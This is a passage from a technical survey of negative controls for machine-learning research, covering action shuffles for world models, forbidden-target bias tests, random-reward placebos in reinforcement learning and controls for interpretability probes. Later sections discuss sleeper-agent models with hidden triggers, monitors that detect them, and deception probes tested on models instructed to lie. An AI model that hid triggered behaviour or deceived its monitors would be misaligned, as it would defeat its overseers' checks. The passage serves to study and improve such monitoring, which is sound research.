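Suppose the dot is at 0 and a push moves it to 0.1 (right) or −0.1 (left), without noise. One model predicts 0.3 for a right push and 0.1 for a left push. Its squared error is 0.04, all from an offset shared by both actions. A second model predicts −0.01 for a right push and 0.01 for a left push. Its squared error is only 0.0121, but all of it is action-specific, and the two directions are reversed. If the goal is far to the right, a planner will choose correctly with the first model and wrongly with the second, despite the second model's lower error. Shared error can still matter, though. If the goal is at 0.1, the first model predicts that a left push will land exactly on it, so the planner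 will choose the wrong direction.

The action-specific error depends on the size and the direction of the response. Let g be the size of the predicted differences divided by the size of the real ones. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Dividing the action-specific error by the size of the real differences, squared, gives

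Q = 1 + g² − 2gc

A perfect response has Q = 0, and no response has Q = 1. If the direction is poor, with c = 0.3, a response of the correct size (g = 1) gives Q = 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is worse than ignoring the action. The lowest Q at this c is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, reached when g = c. Squared-error training can therefore reward a model for shrinking its response instead of correcting its direction. When Min and colleagues trained a model further on Push-T, g fell from 0.71 to 0.25 at 20 model steps ahead, with no clear improvement in direction.

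An action shuffle raised the error in all 20 combinations of five kinds of world model and four tasks. Measuring the responses of four of these kinds with forks gave a Q above 1 in 6 of 16 combinations, so in those 6 the model's response to the action was worse than no response. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Rise in error after a shuffle | Size g | Direction c | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
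| PLDM, TwoRoom | 13,700% | 1.005 | 0.967 | 0.067 |
| PreJEPA, TwoRoom | 464% | 1.007 | 0.432 | 1.145 |
| DINO-WM, TwoRoom | 2,360% | 1.048 | 0.288 | 1.495 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 547% | 0.821 | 0.073 | 1.554 |
| DreamerV3, Push-T | 34% | 1.003 | 0.332 | 1.339 |

PLDM's result on TwoRoom shows that a model can pass the fork test. Shuffling the actions raised DINO-WM's error on the same task to more than 20 times its original value, yet its response, though nearly the right size, was mostly in the wrong direction.

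Part of the disagreement comes from the horizon, since the shuffle covered one model step and the fork results in the table cover five. DreamerV3's Q on Push-T was 0.837 after one step, so the direction got worse as its predictions built on each other. PreJEPA and DINO-WM also received blank inputs in place of some earlier frames, which may have hurt their scores.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found with a similar test that LeWorldModel's predicted effects were too large and pointed in the wrong direction, while PreJEPA's were too small.

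A fork test can need its own negative control. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) split the history of simulated companies into three branches, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting. It measured how much closer each prediction was to the outcome of its own branch than to the outcomes of the other branches. A forecast made without the branch's actions can still score above or below zero, depending on how the outcomes are spaced, so the study subtracted that forecast's score. Its own method then scored slightly above zero, at 0.024, while two others scored −0.040 and −0.036, worse than the forecast that ignored the actions.

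### Which error matters for choosing actions

Min and colleagues also tested whether the larger part of the error harms a planner's choices most. For each of the four tasks, they took 256 new starting states and 300 candidate action sequences per state. They replaced either the shared part or the action-specific part of each prediction with its true value, and checked how well the corrected predictions ranked the candidates by their real distance from the goal. A working robot couldn't do this, since it requires knowing the real outcomes.

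The shared part of the error was larger than the action-specific part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the action-specific part still led to a better ranking and a better choice of the top 30 candidates than correcting the shared part, with a rank correlation 0.14 to 0.29 higher. Correcting the shared part had no clear advantage on either measure in any of the 16 combinations.

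The comparison favors the action-specific correction because it uses the true differences between 300 outcomes, whereas the shared correction uses only their average. Which error is larger also depends on which actions the test includes. With four sampled actions per state instead of 300 candidates from a planner, the action-specific error was larger in 15 of 16 combinations. A planner's final candidates are probably more alike, so the model has smaller differences to mispredict.

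A separate experiment with LeWorldModel had the opposite result on Push-T and Reacher, where correcting the shared part led to better actions. Neither part is always more important, so a team should measure both on the kinds of action its planner will consider.

Improving the response doesn't reliably improve planning either. Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with several objectives meant to make its responses more accurate, and none clearly raised its success rate compared with ordinary training of the same length. On Reacher, one objective cut Q by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

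## Placebo outcomes and placebo training signals

Researchers can replace a model's target with a placebo outcome instead of shuffling its actions. A placebo outcome is something the model isn't supposed to predict or its actions can't affect. Researchers can also replace the training signal with a placebo that lacks the information they credit for an improvement.

### Testing an algorithm on a forbidden target

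St George's, a medical school in London, once used an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. The algorithm could have looked accurate if checked against more past decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for this kind of problem.

Nobody can directly observe whether an applicant would do well, so the test uses one or more permissible targets, such as grades, and a forbidden one, such as gender. The algorithm passes if it predicts the permissible targets better than the forbidden one. It may still predict the forbidden target to some extent, because the two can be correlated in the population. With one permissible target, the test has four steps:

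1. For each target, use a calibration set to fit a curve that turns the algorithm's score f into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)). This is called Platt scaling.
2. On new data, compute each person's log loss for both targets.
3. Subtract the loss on the permissible target from the loss on the forbidden one.
4. Test the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero or less, meaning that the algorithm predicts the forbidden target at least as well.

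With several permissible targets, the test ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the forbidden target tends to rank worst.

The null hypothesis is that the algorithm has the flaw, so an algorithm passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the algorithm may predict the forbidden and permissible targets equally well, or the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

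Coston tried this on a model that used law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible targets were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted target for 45.7% of people, and the model passed (p ≈ 0). Race, recorded as white or non-white, was the best-predicted target for 91% of people, and the model didn't pass (p ≈ 1). A second model, trained to hide race, didn't pass for race either. Without the calibration step, both models would have passed.

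Calibration doesn't remove the effect of how common each outcome is on log loss. In these data, 93% of people were white. Suppose an algorithm gives everyone the same score. After calibration, it predicts that each person has a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. Its average log loss is about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it seems to predict race much better, although its score contains no information.

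Coston's check on family income shows the same problem. The model's loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, which is also the share of people outside the top income group, but its AUROC for identifying people in that group was only 0.54. The AUROCs of 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades are better evidence of a problem with race, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common each outcome is.

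The bias can also help a bad model pass. If 5% of all answers are deceptive and half of all answers come from role-play prompts, a useless deception probe will have a much lower loss for deception than for role-play. A skill score would largely solve this, because it compares each loss with the loss from always predicting the base rate.

The second example was COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The permissible target was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed the test for age (p ≈ 1) and narrowly failed it for race (p = 0.025504, against a threshold of 0.025 after correcting for two tests). An appendix table gives p ≈ 0 for what appears to be the same race comparison, so the result seems sensitive to details of the analysis.

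Even a clear pass would have been weak evidence that the score is valid. Re-arrest depends on policing as well as crime, so a score could predict re-arrest better than race and still be a poor measure of who commits crimes. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the score for them too.

### Placebo outcomes for world models

A placebo outcome can expose a problem that an action shuffle misses. Suppose the dot on a line drifts 0.1 left or right at every step, always in the same direction within an episode. An operator sees the direction of the drift and holds a joystick that way, but the joystick is unplugged. The model receives the dot's current position and the joystick's direction.

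The joystick reveals the drift, so it reduces the error on the next position from 0.0125 to 0.0025. Shuffling the actions raises the error to 0.0225, as it would if the joystick moved the dot. But when a second model predicts the dot's previous position from the same inputs, the joystick reduces that model's error by almost the same amount. The current action can't have moved the dot in the past, so it must carry information about something other than its own effect.

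This placebo meets both validity conditions, because the action can't affect the past and the drift influences the previous position as well as the next one. Other candidates meet them less reliably:

| Placebo outcome | Can the action affect it? | Does it share the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| A frame from before the action, which the model hasn't received | No | Yes, if whatever guided the action was already present |
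| An object out of reach | Not directly, but a moving camera would change how it looks | Only if its movement is related to the choice of action |
| Time since the episode began | No | Only for biases linked to the stage of the task |
| A random number | No | No |

An object that never moves is a poor placebo outcome because a model can predict it perfectly with or without the action. In a simulator, you can check whether an object is really out of the action's reach by running different actions from the same state and comparing what happens to the object.

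A team can use objects out of reach as a placebo outcome without retraining the model, by measuring prediction error only in the part of the image that shows those objects. If the placebo outcome is earlier frames or elapsed time, the team usually has to train a new predictor with the same data and tuning as the original. In both cases, real actions shouldn't improve predictions more than shuffled ones do.

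An action may still have a real effect when the placebo test fails. The log would look the same if the joystick worked and the operator held it in one direction throughout each episode. The recorded data therefore can't show whether the action has an effect, and the team needs a fork or randomly chosen actions to find out.

### Training on the wrong observations

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a way to train a language model to predict what happens next, in the hope that it will then choose better actions. The model reads a task, the current observation and an action, and predicts the next observation. It gets a reward if its prediction is close enough to the actual observation. The study measured prediction accuracy before and after training and included a blinded human evaluation. These checks can show that the predictions improved, but not that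 better predictions are why the agent completes more tasks.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that explanation with two placebos. They compared four conditions:

- **Untrained:** the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.
- **True observations:** the reward is 1 if the prediction is similar enough to what really happened, and 0 otherwise.
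- **Mismatched observations:** the same rule, but the target is a real observation from elsewhere in the training data.
- **Coin flips:** the reward is 0 or 1 at random, whatever the model writes.

All three trained versions used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same prompts, number of steps and settings. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO made the responses with rewards above the group's average more likely.

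The main test was ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. Each model tried every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@64 is the share of tasks with at least one success. Another language model judged the accuracy of predictions on 1,200 new transitions. Agents ran both with and without a list of currently allowed actions.

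| Training signal | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, with list | Pass@64, with list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, training on true observations raised pass@1 by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the model's predictions much worse than before training, and training on coin flips produced 73%. Correct content raised pass@1 by 2.8 points over mismatched observations and 6.9 over coin flips, but it didn't increase the share of tasks solved at least once. Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three.

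Coin flips also raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, compared with 11 for true observations. So even an improvement in prediction accuracy isn't necessarily due to the content of the training signal. Coin flips didn't improve accuracy in a second environment, ScienceWorld, where it was 37% before training, 72% after training with true observations and 34% after training with coin flips. Pass@1 stayed below 2% in every condition.

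Much of the shared gain on ALFWorld may come from wasting fewer steps. With the list, 63% of the untrained model's steps produced no action that the environment carried out, compared with 14–20% for the three trained versions. The share of steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 25% to about 2–3%. Che and colleagues also found that the trained models compared alternative actions more often, but still in no more than 13% of the sampled steps with the list.

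### How well matched the placebos were

Neither placebo removes only the correct content. A mismatched observation is still a realistic description of an ALFWorld scene, so the reward can teach the model to write such descriptions. Coin-flip rewards can't teach this, but they may change how much the model learns from each group. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight responses get the same reward. This happens in 1 group in 128 with coin flips. It probably happens more often with real scores, because some observations are very easy or very hard to predict.

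A third placebo avoids this difference. Che and colleagues scored the predictions against the true observations, then shuffled the scores within each group. Each group kept the same number of rewards, but the rewards no longer depended on which prediction was right. With the list, pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4% and pass@64 from 83.9% to 71.5%. By this measure, about a third of the original gain in pass@1 depended on rewarding the right predictions, compared with about a tenth as measured with mismatched observations.

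Shuffling the scores for mismatched observations reduced pass@1 by only 2.8 points. It also raised prediction accuracy from 27% to 50%, so better predictions again went with worse performance.

The small differences are uncertain because the confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs. The original method's success rate was 32.6%, plus or minus 2.1 points over three runs, so a 2.8-point gap could be partly due to chance. But a second method, which trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the next observation, gave a similar gap. Its pass@1 was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

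Che and colleagues then used coin flips to train a model that browses websites from screenshots. Pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, or from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks (95% interval for the gain: 1 to 19 tasks). They present this as a simpler way to train such agents, since it needs no description of the next screenshot. But they didn't train a version on true observations, so the experiment can't show how much performance the simpler method loses.

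### Why random rewards can help

Training with random rewards can improve a language model's accuracy in mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its accuracy was 49.4% before training and rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 with random rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage.

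Random rewards favor right and wrong answers equally on average, so it isn't obvious how they could do this. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can go. Once a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect but penalties still do, so on average the updates lower its probability. A word that starts with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, so it never reaches this limit. Clipping therefore favors whatever the model already tends to write.

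Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were more accurate with code than without, and training with random rewards raised the share containing code from 65% to over 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark it completed none. When they trained it on newly generated long arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format, which had lowered the model's initial score. The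 memorization is well documented, but the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that memorization explains the whole gain.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model also improved with random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% in one run without clipping, before that run became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. They conclude that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already right.

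Their formula for this damage doesn't explain why accuracy goes up. If n of G responses are right, correct rewards give them a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, and random rewards remove the same amount on average. With 12 right answers out of 16, both amounts are 3. Random rewards therefore give no average push towards right answers, however strong the model is.

The prompt may also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo 2 model reading strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

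All the agents Che and colleagues trained were also Qwen2.5 models. It's unclear how much of the gain coin flips would reproduce in another model family, so a team using a different model would need to rerun the placebo.

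## Is the information in the network, and does the network use it?

Researchers can train a second probe on placebo labels and check how well it learns them. They can also keep the real labels and swap the network for an untrained one, or give a classifier only the text. These controls help to show whether the activations contain the information. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

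### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this even if the activations held no information about grammar, by recognizing each word and memorizing its usual part of speech.

Their control task measures how well a probe can memorize. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. If they drew "verb" for "dog", it counted as a verb in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

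| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and raised selectivity, the gap between real and meaningless-tag accuracy, by 12 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

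The control depends on how the random labels are assigned. If every occurrence of a word got a fresh random tag, a probe could learn nothing that carried over to new sentences, so every probe would score near chance on the control and look highly selective. Assigning one tag per word lets the probe succeed through the shortcut that worried Hewitt and Liang. For a deception probe that might just recognize prompt templates, the equivalent is one random label per template. The same templates then have to appear in both the training and test sets, because a probe can't memorize the label of a template that isn't in its training set.

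Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers. Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity for this reason. Its own probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had ranked it best. The random tags depend on the word, which the activations encode, so the control score can't be attributed to the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

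*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut, a hidden state's position in the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The paper's probes predict whether a state will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than this second control, by an average of 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B. Position can't explain that difference, because the shuffle leaves each position's success rate unchanged.

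### Random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, but only by chance, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests at once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need the same kind of check. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds an explanation there too, finding one in a trained network isn't good evidence that training produced it. Correcting for multiple tests removes only the easiest false positives. A random network still passes on a lot of information about its input, so a probe on it can do much better than chance.

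The study trained probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on 100 copies with random weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already available in the vectors that represent individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The difference between the trained and random scores measures what training added.

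The study proposes a family of such null models, each suited to a different claim:

| Null model | What a higher score on the real network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The information isn't just a product of the input and the architecture |
| Only the layers random, word vectors kept | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | That block matters |
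| An earlier training checkpoint | The information appeared later in training |
| Activations rotated at random | The method depends on the original coordinates |
| Labels shuffled | The activations are related to the labels |

The right null depends on the method. For example, rotating the activations is an informative control only for methods that treat individual neurons as meaningful. An ordinary linear probe refitted after the rotation scores the same as before, because refitting can rotate its weights to match.

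Tests with random weights have also exposed a problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often score these features by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes the feature, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

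As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared. Scores fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores. The features in the random networks probably scored well because they responded consistently to particular words. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe but needs no learned computation. The trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

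Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They froze either the directions of the features or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on all four measures:

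| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a labeled concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The limited-movement baseline isn't purely random, because its directions can still move toward useful ones. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a cosine similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

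Supervised measures, which check features against concepts that people have labeled, should be harder to pass by accident, but each still needs its own random baseline. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these measures with automated interpretability and reconstruction. In its tests using the single best feature for each labeled concept, all the autoencoders clearly beat the network's raw activation channels, selected the same way. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess models, where the right answers are known, in which autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But two of the four measures in the table above also use known answers, and the random baselines nearly matched or beat the trained autoencoders on both. Supervised measures also cover only the concepts for which someone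 has labels.

### A baseline that sees only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the same examples, labels and data splits as the probe, but takes the text as input instead of the activations. It could be a word-count model or a separate language model that reads the whole exchange. If it matches the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that the activations offer anything beyond what a reader could get from the text, though the network may still encode the property.

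A win for the probe is harder to interpret. When the weights are fixed and the network receives only text, its activations h are a function of that text x. They can't hold more information about a label y than the text does:

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

The best possible text-only classifier would therefore do at least as well as any probe. If a real text-only classifier does worse, the network may have made the information easier to extract, or the baseline may be too weak. For example, whether a false answer contradicts something the model has learned depends on the model's training, so a classifier that only counts words can't detect it, but a second language model with similar training might. The comparison is most useful with a strong, well-tuned baseline that receives everything the network had received by that point, including any hidden instructions.

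A similar control keeps the trained word vectors but randomizes the layers that process them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied it to a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world, based on probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. In the small model Pythia-160M, the word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better, and the improvement was statistically significant, but much of the location information was already in the word vectors. Those vectors were learned in training, so this baseline has more information than the text alone provides.

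Tools that describe activations in ordinary language need a text-only comparison even more. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that such a tool can reconstruct the prompt from the activations and infer a plausible description from the prompt. They cite recent studies that found this problem severe and common.

### Presence can be enough

A monitor can detect a behavior without finding its cause. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. Researchers built a detector from the difference between a model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector identified triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99.

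The researchers suggested that the two kinds of activation were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Running the detector with random directions would test this. If random directions also scored highly, the wording of the questions would explain little of the detector's success, although the detector would still work on that model.

Whether the network uses the information matters when someone claims that the network acts on it, or plans to change the network's behavior by changing its activations. Information can be present, even deliberately added, and have little effect. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied five versions of a vision-language model in *Cosine Misleads*, each trained to produce latents that match relevant parts of an image before it answers. The versions whose latents matched best had the lowest accuracy. Replacing the latents with those from a different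 question changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.6 points, and no other corruption changed it by much more than four points. The model evidently got most of the information it needed from something other than these latents.

### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

Ablation is a common test of use. A linear probe has a direction ŵ in activation space, and researchers remove it from each activation vector h while the network runs:

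h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

To test whether a network uses a fact, researchers ablate the part of its activations that a probe reads. If the network then does worse at its task, they conclude that it needed the information, and if nothing changes, that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose the activations hold two copies of a fact, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If the network also uses the second copy, its behavior won't change, however much it depends on the fact. If it uses the first, its behavior will collapse even though the fact is still available.

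The remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang did this with small networks that tracked a running state, such as whether a string of bits so far contained an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply brackets were nested. On parity, the original probe on a Mamba network had an accuracy of 0.987 before the ablation, and the new probe had an accuracy of 0.988 after it. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

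A better test removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. This can take dozens of directions, and removing that many can damage a network whatever they encode, so the control removes the same number of random directions. Losses below are shares of the network's accuracy above chance, and each layer has 128 dimensions.

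| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 on average | 97% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, Transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, Transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Bracket depth, LSTM | 32 | 57% | 28% |

On parity and a similar task, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks barely used the information. Removing the whole set lowered performance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. The bracket results show why the random control is necessary. A 93% drop is weaker evidence when removing random directions alone causes a 59% drop. The comparison at 32 directions is much more informative.

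This test also has limits. In one parity run, removing 23 directions brought the probe down to chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. It may have stored the answer in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect. In larger pretrained models, the probe reached chance before the limit in only 4 of 16 runs. The removed directions may also carry other information that the task needs. Removing random directions is a poor control for this because they are less likely to overlap with anything important.

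### Steering against random directions

Steering adds a direction v to the activations instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. But adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a network, and a disrupted model may also stop answering normally. The basic control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and positions. Suppose steering cuts a model's refusal rate from 90% to 20%. If random vectors leave it at about 88%, the effect depends on the direction. If they cut it to 30%, most of the effect comes from the size of the added vector.

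Random vectors are an easy control to beat because, in a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 1/√d with any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation by only about 0.16 along any one feature. Beating this control shows that the chosen direction is unusual, but a direction for an unrelated concept might have worked just as well.

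A stricter control computes the steering vector in the same way but with shuffled labels. Many steering vectors are the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Shuffling the prompts between the sets, recomputing the difference and rescaling it to the original length gives a vector that tends to lie along directions in which activations naturally vary. In a related control for single-direction ablation, Jiang used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing them eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. Vectors for unrelated concepts are another good comparison.

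A steering effect that passes all these controls still doesn't show how the network normally produces the behavior. Barez and colleagues point out that steering may change several features at once, or work through a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use.

### Splitting a probe into features

A probe's direction can combine features that influence behavior with others that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds for a probe that distinguishes true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though this is more than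 the roughly two expected by chance.

They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped. They also measured how much the probe's own output changed, relative to its original size.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
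| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe affected its output three times as much as the features high on both lists did, but affected the model's answers only half as much. They also made up more of the activation (13.9% of its length against 5.7%), so the size of the change doesn't explain their smaller effect on the answers.

Removing the probe's whole direction still flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the probe did contain useful information about what causes them. By Jiang's argument, that figure measures how sensitive the model is to this direction, not how many answers depend on information about truth. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on how strongly each feature is active as well as how closely it aligns with the probe. Removing these features flipped 17.6% of the answers. The weak link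 with behavior therefore comes partly from judging features by the probe's weights alone.

The study covers one layer of one model. The gap was also smaller when the team ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of the answers, and an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%. The flips didn't make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

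## Does the probe track deception or something that goes with it?

A deception probe can pass the random-label and random-weight controls and still detect something that accompanies deception rather than deception itself. Those controls check whether the activations hold information related to the labels, but several properties can fit the same labels. If every lie in a training set also breaks an instruction, a probe for lies and a probe for broken instructions learn from identical examples. A forbidden-target test can't separate them either, because it needs examples in which the two properties differ.

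### When truth and the expected answer have the same label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
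| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model replies with one of two letters. Each trial assigns the letters to 0 and 1 at random, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model answers honestly. In those trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on new ally trials doesn't show which one it learned, because the two are equal there as well.

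On rival trials the labels are opposites, and the probe's AUROCs for them must sum to one. Swapping the labels reverses the correct order of every pair of trials that the AUROC compares. Every pair that was right is now wrong, and the reverse, while a tie counts as half in both cases. Therefore

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

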